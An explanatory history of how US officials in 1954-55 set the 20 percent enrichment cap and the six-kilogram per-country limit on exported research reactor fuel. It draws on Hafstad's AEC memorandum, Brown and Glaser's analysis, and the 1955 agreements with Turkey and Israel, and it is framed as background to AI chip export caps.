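# Enrichment and quantity limits on US research reactor fuel, and the chip export caps that resemble them

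## Enriched uranium, research reactors and the 1954 decision to share them

From 1955 the United States supplied research reactor fuel to dozens of countries under agreements that capped enrichment at 20 percent and typically limited each country to six kilograms of uranium-235. Within three years American officials were allowing exports of weapon-grade fuel, and the quantity limit had lost its original purpose. After 1978 they gradually returned to the 20 percent cap, but nobody restored the quantity limit. The country-by-country ceilings on advanced AI chips in American rules and proposals of 2025 and 2026 resemble that quantity limit. How close the resemblance is depends on what the uranium limits were for.

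### Uranium-235 and enrichment

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element whose atoms differ slightly in weight. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235 (U-235), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Unlike uranium-238, U-235 readily sustains a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, the split releases energy and two or three new neutrons, and at least one of those splits another nucleus. Enrichment means both the percentage of U-235 by weight in a batch of uranium and the industrial process of raising that percentage.

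The work is hard because the isotopes behave alike chemically. In April 1946 the State Department issued a press release, reprinted by the educational site Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), on "denaturing", the idea of spoiling a nuclear explosive by mixing in a chemically identical isotope. The department explained that ordinary chemistry could not separate such isotopes, so a country would need plants of the same general type as the wartime ones at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though smaller. It estimated that building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. Low enrichment relies on the same principle, since a recipient without an enrichment plant cannot remove the uranium-238.

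Understanding the later agreements requires distinguishing the total mass of uranium in a batch of enriched uranium from the mass of its U-235 alone, called the contained U-235. For example, 30 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment contains 30 × 0.20 = 6 kilograms of U-235.

Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and anything at 20 percent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). "Weapon-grade" usually means above 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects civilian nuclear material, uses the 20 percent line today. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace that line to the American export decisions of 1954.

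A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction that grows, so each split has to cause more than one further split. The reaction loses neutrons when they escape through the surface of the material or when a nucleus captures them without splitting. As enrichment falls, a neutron is more likely to hit uranium-238, which often captures it and rarely splits. A larger mass can compensate because it has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. At an enrichment of a few percent, the losses to uranium-238 are too great for any mass to offset.

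As enrichment falls, the amount of uranium needed for an explosion rises faster than dilution alone would explain. Using an American estimate from 1954, Brown and Glaser calculate that the minimum amount of uranium for an explosion equal to a thousand tons of TNT is about 13 times larger at 20 percent enrichment than at 93 percent. If only the amount of U-235 mattered, the factor would be 93/20, or a little under five. So the amount of U-235 must itself roughly triple.

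### What a research reactor does

A reactor holds the chain reaction steady. Power stations use the heat it produces, while research reactors use the neutrons and usually discard the heat. Physicists scatter neutron beams off crystals to learn how the atoms are arranged. Doctors have used the beams in therapy, chemists and biologists use the radioactive isotopes that neutrons create, and engineers put metals and fluids near the core to see how radiation damages them. The United States had built 19 research reactors by 1954 and was still running 15 of them, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a secret staff memorandum of that year.

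Research reactor users want a high neutron flux, meaning many neutrons crossing each square centimeter per second. Enriched fuel makes this easier to achieve. In natural uranium, uranium-238 absorbs so many neutrons that few are left over, and the designer has to build a large core with graphite or heavy water. Those materials absorb very few neutrons and slow the rest, which makes them better at splitting U-235. Ordinary water slows neutrons too but absorbs too many for a natural uranium core. Enriched fuel leaves enough spare neutrons to use ordinary water, which can also serve as coolant and radiation shield, and the core can be smaller. Since the reactor's power fixes the number of splits per second, a smaller core at the same power produces neutrons at the same rate in less space, which raises the flux.

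The reactor designs on offer in 1954 differed in power and in how much U-235 they needed. The "water boiler" was a solution of a uranium salt in a steel vessel, in one case 30 centimeters across, and it normally needed less than a kilogram of U-235. The Atomic Energy Commission priced a 300-kilowatt version at about $300,000 without the building. A "swimming pool" reactor, with metal-clad fuel plates standing in a tank of water, needed at least 2.5 kilograms and cost about $500,000 at one megawatt. The most powerful, the Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho, ran at 30 megawatts with a core loading (the fuel inside the reactor at one time) that contained 4.6 kilograms of U-235.

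None of these cores holds much uranium, but more powerful reactors use it up faster. The nominal fuel cycle was 4,000 days for a 100-kilowatt pool reactor at Oak Ridge and 25 days for the Idaho reactor. A country with a small teaching reactor might never need a second core, while one with a powerful reactor would constantly need fresh fuel and would accumulate spent fuel.

American designers commonly fueled research reactors with uranium enriched to 93 percent. This was unremarkable in a country that already had nuclear weapons, but it became a problem once the US government proposed to sell the reactors abroad.

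### From secrecy to bilateral agreements

Until 1954 American law effectively ruled such sales out. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the whole nuclear program secret and put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the AEC oversaw research, kept physical control of nuclear weapons until their release to the military, and administered a licensing system that amounted to a ban on exporting nuclear material and technology. The secrecy was based on a judgment American officials had reached that same year, that developing atomic energy for power and for bombs involved much of the same work.

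The policy did not preserve the US monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in August 1953, and Britain had the bomb as well. On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers donate uranium and other fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. The program became known as Atoms for Peace.

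An agency of that kind would take years to negotiate, and the IAEA was not founded until 1957. American officials did not want to wait, so they began what the *Special Report on the U.S. Interim Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) describes as interim programs for friendly countries, including a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and technical help with building reactors.

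On August 30, 1954, Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act, which allowed American companies to export nuclear technology and material to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Each country first had to sign a bilateral "agreement for cooperation" setting out the terms. Two weeks earlier, the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, had adopted a directive, NSC 5431/1, that called for the government to help selected countries build small reactors, without paying for the construction, and to set aside a reasonable amount of U-235 for them.

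The Council required that the uranium be "of less than weapon quality", according to a memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of reactor development. Brown and Glaser give the wording as "of less than weapons grade". The difference matters because a limit of less than weapon-grade, in the term's present sense, would allow uranium enriched to 80 percent. Hafstad's wording is probably more reliable, because he wrote within weeks of the directive and had to carry it out. He also noted that no one in the government had ever officially determined which enrichments the phrase covered.

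### Why Washington wanted to share

Officials were fairly open with one another that propaganda was a prominent motive. Krige argues in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* that Eisenhower wanted to draw attention away from a weapons build-up in which the American stockpile grew from 841 warheads in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. Krige also quotes a planning idea that the United States should donate an amount of material that it could easily spare and the Soviet Union would struggle to match.

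Krige presents the program as a response to the outcry over the Bravo hydrogen bomb test, whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Krige dates the test to March 1953, but it took place in March 1954, three months after Eisenhower's speech. The outcry therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, though it may explain the hurry of the following summer.

Four days before NSC 5431/1, Central Intelligence Agency analysts drafted *Political and Psychological Effects of a US Program for Cooperation* (1954), an estimate of how other countries would respond. They expected "important political and psychological benefits". They thought poorer countries in Asia and Latin America would find prestige in taking part, and the United States would gain more good will than concrete concessions. But they also thought that a reactor in only one of Argentina and Brazil would alarm the other,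 and that in tense regions it might be difficult to show that a research reactor added nothing to a country's military potential.

Commercial interests also influenced the decision. At least ten American firms had announced an interest in designing or building research reactors, and four had printed brochures. Brown and Glaser note that a research reactor was the usual first step toward nuclear power, so a firm that sold one had a better chance of later selling a far more lucrative power station. The government needed the firms because private industry was reluctant to invest in nuclear power, and Krige describes how the AEC used Cold War rivalry to make up for the weak economic case.

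Influence was another motive. According to the Arms Control Association's account, secrecy ended largely because of fear that Moscow would soon offer its own reactors and win over the developing world. The CIA analysts thought such an offer unlikely, but the fear persisted. When Eisenhower widened the program in March 1955, its stated aims included reducing Soviet influence, keeping American leadership, and securing foreign supplies of uranium and thorium.

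### Molotov's objection and the idea of safeguards

The Soviet government had meanwhile raised a substantive objection. In a note to Washington, apparently the aide-memoire of April 27, 1954, Soviet officials argued that donating a small part of each stockpile would leave bomb production untouched. They added that peaceful use could itself increase the supply of weapon material, because a reactor could turn harmless material into explosive material while generating electricity. An English text of the note is among the papers attached to the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954). The officials were right about the physics, since uranium-238 that captures a neutron becomes, after two radioactive decays, plutonium, which works in bombs as U-235 does. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov raised the objection directly with Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in Geneva that May.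 Brown and Glaser call the occasion a disarmament conference, but according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the powers had agreed to meet there about Korea and Indochina.

Molotov's point applied much more to power reactors than to the small reactors that Washington planned to export first. By the AEC's figures, even the 30-megawatt Idaho reactor would make only about 0.6 grams of plutonium a day on 20 percent fuel, or about 220 grams in a year of continuous running, a small fraction of what a bomb needs. The main danger came from large reactors fueled with natural uranium. In February 1955 the AEC sold India ten tons of heavy water for Cirus, a research reactor of this kind that Canada was supplying. India later used Cirus to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. No limit on enriched uranium would have affected Cirus, because it ran on natural uranium.

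Some American officials understood the risk. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's advisory committee, told a State Department official that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would go into the weapons business once it produced plutonium.

Controls like those Rabi had in mind are called safeguards, measures meant to deter or detect the diversion of supplied material to weapons. An early *Report for Atomic Energy Commission* outlined a safeguards system for the future international agency, combining physical security, inspection and bookkeeping for material in storage, reactors, fuel factories and transit. The report suggested mixing a radioactive tracer into enriched uranium so that inspectors could follow it. It predicted lighter controls for research reactors, and it already proposed building some of the protection into the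 fuel by limiting enrichment to 5 percent for most power reactors.

Inspection also caused diplomatic friction. In May 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear program, turned down the standard American research reactor deal and asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions". No international inspectorate existed in 1954, so the United States would have to rely on a recipient's promise, whatever checks it could write into a bilateral agreement, and its control over the fuel.

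That control meant the AEC had to decide how enriched the exported fuel could be and how much of it any one country could hold. Uranium enriched to 93 percent, the usual American choice, was of weapon quality. Natural uranium was not, but exporting only that would have ruled out the small, cheap core that made the program attractive. Between the two, lower enrichment made the fuel worse for a bomb but the reactor somewhat harder to build. The amount also mattered, because a hundred kilograms of uranium might be useful to a bomb-maker even if one kilogram was not.

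## 1954: how the Atomic Energy Commission set the limits

In a memorandum in the late summer of 1954, Lawrence Hafstad proposed limits on how enriched exported fuel could be and how much of it one country could hold. The origin of the 20 percent enrichment limit was obscure for decades. The historian Andrew Brown found Hafstad's memorandum in the US National Archives, according to Science & Global Security's *Editors' Note*, and in 2016 he and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University published an analysis of it in that journal.

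The archive copy of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) report is an unsigned draft. An online library of documents on fissile materials attributes it to Hafstad and gives only the year. The contents narrow the date, since Hafstad cites the National Security Council's directive of August 13 and refers to a panel of consultants that was due to be set up by October 1. He addressed the report to the AEC's general manager and drafted the recommendations that the general manager would put to the commissioners.

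### Defining weapon quality

The Council had asked for uranium of less than weapon quality, and Hafstad had to decide what that meant. He began with the strictest reading, which counts uranium as weapon quality if it can produce a nuclear explosion under any circumstances. That reading would have left almost nothing to export. He pointed out in the Atomic Energy Commission memorandum that every reactor contains enough material for a chain reaction and can run out of control, so someone might conceivably use even a reactor as a crude weapon.

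Hafstad had better guidance from two estimates. The first was that uranium must be enriched to at least about 5 percent for an explosion to be possible, even with an unlimited mass. The second, from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, was that uranium at 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Hafstad added that nobody could set a definite upper limit, so 10 percent was a level at which the experts felt confident, not a point where the physics changes abruptly. He recommended that the AEC regard uranium enriched to 10 percent or less as "not of weapons quality" in any amount.

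Above 10 percent he relied on quantity instead. If a country never had enough uranium for one weapon, it could not assemble one. To estimate how much was enough, he used an approximate formula:

kilograms of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

Here C is the fraction of the uranium that is U-235, so it is 0.20 for uranium enriched to 20 percent. The result is the total mass of uranium needed for a one-kiloton explosion (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) in the type of weapon that requires the least material.

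At 20 percent enrichment, C^1.7 is about 0.065, and 2 divided by 0.065 is about 31 kilograms of uranium. One fifth of that, about 6.2 kilograms, is U-235. The exponent is higher than 1 because more dilute uranium requires more U-235.

Hafstad proposed to use this quantity as a ceiling. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent would not be "of weapons significance" as long as "the total quantity held by any one country" stayed within that amount. The ceiling applied to a country's whole stock, so a country with three reactors would have the same allowance as a country with one. Read literally, the wording also covered fuel in storage.

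The formula allowed more uranium at lower enrichments. A country could hold about 50 kilograms at 15 percent and about 100 kilograms, containing 10 kilograms of U-235, at just above 10 percent. At 10 percent there was no limit. Hafstad acknowledged that the formula was of limited use at low enrichments, but he did not try to make the change at 10 percent more gradual.

The ceiling also left no margin of safety in the quantity. Brown and Glaser summarize Hafstad's principle as that no foreign country should receive enough material for a one-kiloton device, but Hafstad set the ceiling at exactly the amount the formula gives for one. He conceded that the maximum quantity might in theory allow a single weapon, but argued that making one "would require the utmost ingenuity". He was relying on that difficulty, and the ceiling mainly ensured that a country would have material for only one attempt.

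Even in 1954, the limit on quantity was easy to overlook. Hafstad used "quality" for a property of the material and "significance" for a combination of enrichment and amount. He recommended that the AEC treat uranium meeting either test as satisfying the Council's directive, which mentioned only quality. In the summary on the first page of his memorandum, he wrote that uranium containing 20 percent U-235 or less was not of weapon quality, but he did not mention the mass limit there.

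### The one-kiloton yardstick

One kiloton was a small yield for a nuclear weapon in 1954. The first nuclear weapons had yields of 15 to 20 kilotons, and by 1952 the United States had fission weapons of 500 kilotons. But one kiloton is still an enormous explosion. Brown and Glaser note that the largest conventional bombs yield about 10 tons, and that the truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 yielded about 2 tons. By choosing one kiloton, Hafstad was asking whether a country could make any real nuclear explosive, even a poor one.

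Brown and Glaser checked Hafstad's formula against computer simulations of critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, at a range of enrichments. They multiplied the simulated masses by a constant fraction and plotted the results alongside Hafstad's curve. The comparison supports how steeply the required amount rises in the formula as enrichment falls. It gives weaker support for the absolute amounts, because those depend on the fraction, which Brown and Glaser seem to have chosen to match the curve.

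They also compared the formula with the IAEA's current standard, the "significant quantity," which is the approximate amount of material for which nobody can exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of contained U-235. Hafstad's formula gives 6.2 kilograms of contained U-235 at 20 percent enrichment and about 2.1 kilograms at 93 percent, so the IAEA's figure is about 4 to 12 times as high. Part of the difference arises because the IAEA includes material that a country would unavoidably lose in processing and manufacturing, while Hafstad assumed the most economical type of weapon and a low yield.

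The two standards also differ on whether uranium enriched below 20 percent can be used directly in an explosive. The IAEA classes it as "indirect use material", which a country cannot make into an explosive without enriching it further or transmuting it in a reactor. Hafstad proposed the mass limit because he believed that a sufficiently ingenious country could use the material as it was. Brown and Glaser observe that the modern definition is not entirely consistent with the analysis behind the 20 percent line.

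### Why 20 percent and not 10

Hafstad advised against capping exports at 10 percent enrichment because of the effect on reactors, although a cap would have been the simplest policy if uranium at that level was safe in any amount. At lower enrichment, a reactor needs more U-235 to make up for the neutrons lost to U-238. Even then, it produces a lower neutron flux at the same power or needs more power for the same flux.

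Hafstad's staff had made only a preliminary analysis, but it pointed clearly to 20 percent enrichment. Lowering enrichment from 93 to 20 percent would raise the amount of U-235 in the core by only 20 to 25 percent, and keeping the flux constant would take a similarly modest increase in power. In most designs, the requirement climbed sharply below 20 percent, and at 10 percent it might be two or three times as high as at 93 percent. A reactor with two or three times the power would cost significantly more, especially if its users wanted a flux above 10 trillion neutrons per square centimeter per second.

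The Atomic Energy Commission memorandum lists specifications for four existing reactors and for versions redesigned to run on less enriched fuel. The total uranium in each redesigned core equals its U-235 content divided by the enrichment.

| Reactor | Contained U-235, existing core | Contained U-235, redesigned core | Total uranium, redesigned core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials Testing Reactor | 4.6 kg at 93% | 5.75 kg at 20% | 28.75 kg |
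| Oak Ridge swimming pool reactor | 2.4 kg at 93% | 3.0 kg at 20% | 15 kg |
| Argonne heavy-water reactor | 1.15 kg at 93% | 1.4 kg at 20% | 7 kg |
| Small water boiler | 0.89 kg at 88% | 0.9 kg at 10% | 9 kg |

The redesigned Materials Testing Reactor would still have run at 30 megawatts, but its average flux would have fallen by about a seventh, from 140 trillion to 120 trillion neutrons per square centimeter per second. Its larger stock of U-235 would have lasted 32 days instead of 25, and few physicists abroad would have turned down a reactor with that performance.

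The water boiler was an exception to the rule about 10 percent fuel. Its fuel was a solution, so its operators only had to dissolve more uranium in the same tank, about 720 grams per liter instead of 78. It needed almost no additional U-235 and lost about 15 percent of its flux. A country content with a 50-kilowatt water boiler could have had a useful reactor that ran on fuel Hafstad considered safe in any amount. The case for 20 percent fuel rested on the more powerful reactors with solid fuel.

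### Fitting more uranium into a fuel plate

American fuel plates usually contained a layer of alloy that was mostly aluminum, with only 10 to 20 percent uranium by weight (a separate figure from the enrichment). With uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, the same alloy would have taken up five to ten times the volume, so the designer would have had to build a larger core or narrow the cooling-water channels.

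The better alternative was to pack more uranium into the same space, but cast alloys with more than 25 percent uranium had not proved satisfactory. Hafstad proposed a sintered material, made by heating uranium oxide and aluminum powder until they bond without melting. In his redesigned swimming pool reactor, this material was 44 percent uranium by weight, compared with about 14 percent in the original alloy, and the fuel layer was 50 percent thicker. In the Materials Testing Reactor, the layer was more than twice as thick, and each fuel assembly had 16 plates instead of 19.

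No American reactor was running on fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, and engineers had done only limited testing of the sintered material. Hafstad admitted that he could not offer detailed designs "on the shelf". He argued that builders would need to change little besides the fuel, and he wanted the AEC to tell American firms about the restriction so that they could revise their designs. He expected the firms to do the preliminary engineering at their own expense and the AEC's share of the testing to be minor.

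Brown and Glaser cite a statement that the American physicist Alvin Weinberg made in August 1955 at an international conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He said that sample fuel elements at 20 percent enrichment, of the type that foreign countries would receive, had already been tested in two American reactors, including the Materials Testing Reactor.

### More plutonium

Lowering the enrichment also increases plutonium production, because the core contains more uranium-238. Hafstad recorded this effect in his table but did not discuss it. According to the Atomic Energy Commission memorandum, the existing Materials Testing Reactor made only 0.01 to 0.02 grams of plutonium a day. Switching it to 20 percent enriched fuel would have raised its output at least thirtyfold, to 0.6 grams a day.

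That was still very little, and nearly all the reactors Hafstad expected to export were much less powerful. Leaving plutonium out of the criteria was reasonable for a program of that size. But it meant he judged the fuel only by what a country could do with the uranium as delivered, not by the plutonium the reactor would make from it. Glaser examined the trade-off between enrichment and plutonium production in a 2006 study, long after research reactors had become more powerful.

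### A line drawn by judgment

The 20 percent limit came from reactor engineering more than from weapons physics. The weapons estimates Hafstad had would have supported a limit of 5 or 10 percent. He chose 20 percent because most reactors performed well at that level and poorly below it, and he used the mass limit to offset the added risk. Brown and Glaser read the memorandum the same way.

*Definition of Weapons-Usable Uranium-233* (Forsberg, Hopper and colleagues, 1998), a later paper by specialists at three American nuclear laboratories, gives a different history of the line. It had to explain the existing line in order to draw an equivalent one for uranium-233. It credits the line to weapon designers who had advised the IAEA and who thought a weapon made from such dilute material would be too large to be practicable, though it accepts that an experienced nation could in theory build one.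 It agrees with the earlier account about the nature of the line, stating outright that officials used technical and political judgment to draw it because weapons physics does not supply a clear one.

Both accounts can be true if the IAEA's advisers endorsed a number already in use, though neither study shows that they did. If they did, they gave the number a stronger meaning than it had before. Hafstad called uranium at 20 percent acceptable in limited quantities, while the IAEA's definition puts any amount below 20 percent in the safer class.

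His 10 percent line also remains in the IAEA's 1993 guidance on the physical protection of nuclear material, which Forsberg and colleagues reproduce. The guidance separates uranium enriched below 10 percent from uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, with stricter protection for the latter. The 10 to 20 percent band is the subject of the present dispute over whether fuel below 20 percent needs a mass limit again.

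### One hundred kilograms for the world

In the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) memorandum, Hafstad also recommended that the AEC, with the president's approval, initially set aside 100 kilograms of U-235 for the whole program, in uranium enriched to 20 percent or less. The AEC would lend the fuel to foreign countries, which would normally buy the reactors from private companies. He judged that the program would not divert a significant amount of material from weapons.

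The government soon announced a reserve of exactly that size. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954) records the announcement in December. The Board, which supervised the execution of National Security Council policy, said the 100 kilograms were for programs of the proposed international agency, whereas Hafstad had wanted the material for bilateral agreements. Officials had probably adopted his total, but this is no evidence that they had also accepted his ceiling for each country. Two weeks later, the *Special Report on the U.S. Interim Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* described the fuel only as "slightly enriched uranium", which Hafstad used to mean uranium at 1 or 2 percent, and contained no limit on quantity.

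Hafstad thought 100 kilograms, including material still in preparation and processing, would provide the first fuel for 3 to 50 facilities. Fifty facilities would have had an average of 2 kilograms of U-235 each, enough for a water boiler or the Argonne heavy-water reactor but not for a swimming pool reactor. The low end probably reflects critical assemblies, which physicists use to study chain reactions at practically no power. Hafstad expected each of these to use about 30 kilograms of U-235, in uranium enriched to only 1 or 2 percent, so three of them would have used up most of the reserve.

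Brown and Glaser consider the plan unrealistic. In their view, Hafstad assumed that most countries would want very small reactors or experiments with almost no power, and would accept fuel at 10 percent or less if necessary. But many customers preferred fuel at 20 percent, partly because American firms sold several reactors based on the Materials Testing Reactor. These typically ran at about 5 megawatts, and their cores held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Brazil started one in 1957 and Denmark another in 1958.

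The first core of a single reactor of this kind came close to the 31-kilogram limit. Replacement fuel would then put the country's total above the limit, because the spent fuel would remain on site for a time. West Germany started two such reactors in 1957 and 1958. At typical loadings and 20 percent enrichment, their cores would together have held 40 to 60 kilograms of uranium.

The criticism is fair, and Hafstad had the figures to anticipate it. His redesign of the Materials Testing Reactor needed 28.75 kilograms of uranium, or 93 percent of what the formula allowed a country, and it would have needed new fuel after about a month. He foresaw that the AEC would have to allocate more material to replace what reactors burned. But he did not compare the size of a core with the ceiling, and he suggested no rule for fresh fuel that arrived before the old fuel had left.

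The formula was even less suited to highly enriched fuel. At 93 percent enrichment, it allowed a country only about 2.3 kilograms of uranium, which Brown and Glaser say was not enough for any research reactor in the megawatt range. Hafstad's table does include one exception, a one-megawatt heavy-water reactor with 1.15 kilograms of U-235 in its core. A country could have fueled that reactor once, but could not have kept a complete second core in reserve. When Washington began to allow weapon-grade exports a few years later, keeping the formula would have meant giving up most of the sales.

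### Where the six kilograms may have come from

The agreements of 1955 typically contained a limit of six kilograms, which Hafstad never mentioned. Two numbers in his memorandum round to six. The formula gives 6.2 kilograms of contained U-235 at 20 percent enrichment, and the largest core in the table, the redesigned Materials Testing Reactor's, holds 5.75 kilograms.

The formula seems the more likely source. Hafstad meant it as a ceiling for a whole country, and the limit in the agreements also applied to a whole country. Someone drafting a short treaty clause from his criteria could have taken the highest permitted enrichment, calculated the allowance at that level, and rounded it down.

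One difficulty with this explanation is that a flat limit of six kilograms applies at every enrichment, whereas Hafstad's allowance grew as enrichment fell and had no upper bound at 10 percent or below. The flat limit would rule out the critical assemblies he wanted to supply, which needed 30 kilograms of U-235 in uranium he considered harmless. A drafter who started from the formula must have either valued simplicity over these distinctions or not known the reasons for them.

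Under the other explanation, officials estimated how much fuel a country would reasonably need and set the limit at six kilograms, one load for the most powerful research reactor available. But that reactor used up its fuel in 32 days, so one load would have been a poor allowance for it. The match is also weak evidence because the table is full of small numbers, and two loads for a swimming pool reactor, at 3.0 kilograms each, also come to six.

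Brown and Glaser trace the 20 percent ceiling to the memorandum but do not discuss the six-kilogram figure. Without a document explaining that figure, its connection to the formula remains an inference. However the drafters chose it, a country that held six kilograms of U-235 at 20 percent enrichment had about 97 percent of the amount Hafstad thought might be enough for a weapon.

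## 1955: the six-kilogram clause and how it worked as a safeguard

Turkey signed the first agreement with a six-kilogram limit. Eisenhower announced his approval on May 3 in *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey* (1955), which describes the agreement as the first for cooperation under the new Atomic Energy Act. A White House release that day said the AEC would lease Turkey up to six kilograms of U-235 from the 100 kilograms the president had approved for research abroad. The two governments signed the agreement on June 10, and it took effect the same day, according to the catalogue record of the State Department's *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses, agreement between United States and Turkey* (1955).

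Other countries soon signed agreements on much the same terms. Israel signed on July 12 and Argentina on July 29, and Brazil's agreement appears soon after Argentina's in the United Nations Treaty Series. Belgium had signed an agreement with the same title on June 15, but that one, like Britain's and Canada's, also covered power reactor technology.

By late February 1957, American officials had negotiated research agreements with 33 countries, and twelve countries had ordered sixteen research reactors from American firms, according to a joint State Department and AEC (1957) progress report to the National Security Council. At six kilograms of U-235 each, the 33 agreements came to 198 kilograms, about twice the original reserve of 100 kilograms. Eisenhower had by then made 20,000 kilograms available for use abroad. The report dates that decision to February 22, 1955, but the year must be 1956,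 because in May 1955 the White House was still taking Turkey's fuel from the original reserve.

### The terms of the Israeli agreement

The Israeli agreement, published in full in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), has ten short articles. Under Article II, the AEC would lease Israel enriched uranium as initial and replacement fuel for research reactors that Israel decided to build in consultation with the AEC. A private organization could own and run such a reactor, but the Israeli government had to keep enough control over the fuel to honor the agreement.

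The same article sets the mass limit. The uranium "transferred by the Commission and in the custody of the Government of Israel" could not at any time contain more than six kilograms of U-235, and its enrichment could not exceed 20 percent. The words "at any time" made the six kilograms a limit on what Israel held, not on what it received over the years. A country with a copy of Hafstad's redesigned Materials Testing Reactor, which needed 5.75 kilograms every 32 days, could have received about 66 kilograms of U-235 a year within the rules, as long as it kept sending the old fuel back.

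The same sentence adds a pipeline allowance. On top of the six kilograms, Israel could hold whatever additional amount the AEC thought necessary to keep its reactors running efficiently and continuously while used fuel was cooling in Israel or while fuel was in transit. Fuel that has just come out of a reactor is intensely radioactive and gives off heat, so operators usually leave it under water for months before they ship it. Without the allowance, a reactor with close to six kilograms in its core would have had to shut down while its used fuel cooled. The drafters set no maximum for the additional amount.

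The stated purpose was to make possible "the maximum usefulness of the six (6) kilograms". The six kilograms were for use in reactors, and cooling fuel was allowed in addition. The limit therefore seems at least as much an allotment of reactor fuel as a ceiling derived from weapons physics. Neither the Israeli text nor the White House release on Turkey gives a security reason for the number.

When a fuel element needed replacing, Israel had to return it to the AEC. Israel could not alter the element's form or content first unless the two sides agreed otherwise. That ruled out dissolving the fuel to recover plutonium or leftover uranium. These terms also followed the policy of the National Security Council, which ordinarily wanted used fuel to go to American chemical plants or to plants under acceptable international arrangements.

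Because the AEC leased the uranium, the fuel remained American property. At the price the AEC set in November 1956, about $16 per gram of U-235 at 20 percent enrichment, six kilograms were worth about $96,000. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, found that the AEC saw a psychological advantage in keeping ownership but did not consider ownership critical, since safeguards would apply to the material anyway. The agreement ran until July 11, 1960. Unless the parties renewed it, Israel then had to return all the leased fuel to the United States at its own expense.

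Article VI made Israel responsible for the safeguards. The Israeli government promised to maintain whatever measures were necessary to keep the uranium safe and in its agreed use, to record each reactor's power level and fuel consumption, and to report on them once a year. If the AEC asked, its representatives could "observe from time to time" the condition and use of the leased material and the performance of the reactor. The article gave them no express right to take samples, arrive unannounced or look anywhere else in the country. Ozga writes that early American agreements allowed inspections at any time and in any place. That is much broader than the Israeli text, and may better describe the power reactor agreements, which had tighter controls.

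In Article VII, Israel guaranteed that it would not use anything it received for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose. It also could not pass material to another country without the AEC's consent, so two recipients could not lawfully pool their six-kilogram allowances. The agreement set no penalty for breaking these promises.

### Why limit the quantity

Ozga calls the limits on quantity and enrichment "structural threat management", meaning that the supplier shaped a country's nuclear program so that it contained less to misuse. The agreements do not explain how a mass limit was supposed to protect anyone, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct from their terms and Hafstad's memorandum.

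A mass limit helps even if nobody notices a diversion, while inspection helps only if someone notices early enough to act. A government that seized all six kilograms would have slightly less than Hafstad's minimum for a single weapon, with nothing to spare for a test or manufacturing losses. It would also lose the use of its reactor and could hardly expect more fuel. Few governments would think this worthwhile, so the AEC could manage with light inspection.

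Small stocks are also easier to account for. A 1 percent uncertainty in the accounts could conceal the loss of 60 grams from a six-kilogram stock, but 10 kilograms from a thousand-kilogram stock. Ozga cites a study that the AEC commissioned from a contractor, Vitro, which estimated that even with a 90 percent chance of detection, a country could divert enough material from one power reactor to build a weapon within five years. A six-kilogram stock left far less material to divert gradually.

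The AEC could do much of the checking from Washington, because it knew how much uranium it had shipped and how much had come back. A reactor consumes about 1.25 grams of U-235 per megawatt-day (one megawatt sustained for one day), so the AEC could use the annual reports of power levels to estimate how much U-235 the reactor should have consumed. A five-megawatt reactor that ran for 190 days would have consumed about 1.2 kilograms. If it had started with six, the returned fuel should have contained about 4.8 kilograms. If the AEC measured only 4, it would have had to ask what had happened to the other 800 grams.

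This check depended on honest reports and on getting the fuel back unaltered, although a government trying to hide a diversion would also have had to invent a plausible operating history. The results could come late, since the AEC could not measure the fuel until it had cooled and crossed the ocean. The AEC could tolerate the delay because so little was at stake in each load.

If something was wrong, the AEC could refuse to send the next load of fuel. This sanction was more practical than anything in the text of the agreement, and it needed no cooperation from the recipient. It was most effective against powerful reactors, which would soon stop without new fuel. A 100-kilowatt pool reactor like the one at Oak Ridge could run on one load for about eleven years, but it needed only about half of the six kilograms, so a country that could most easily ignore the threat also had less to divert.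 A country with several small reactors could have been an exception.

According to Ozga, officials expected that the planned IAEA's duty to prevent stockpiling would keep the amount of fuel in any one country comparatively small. They were also reassured that a government that seized its fuel would still have to process it before it could make a weapon.

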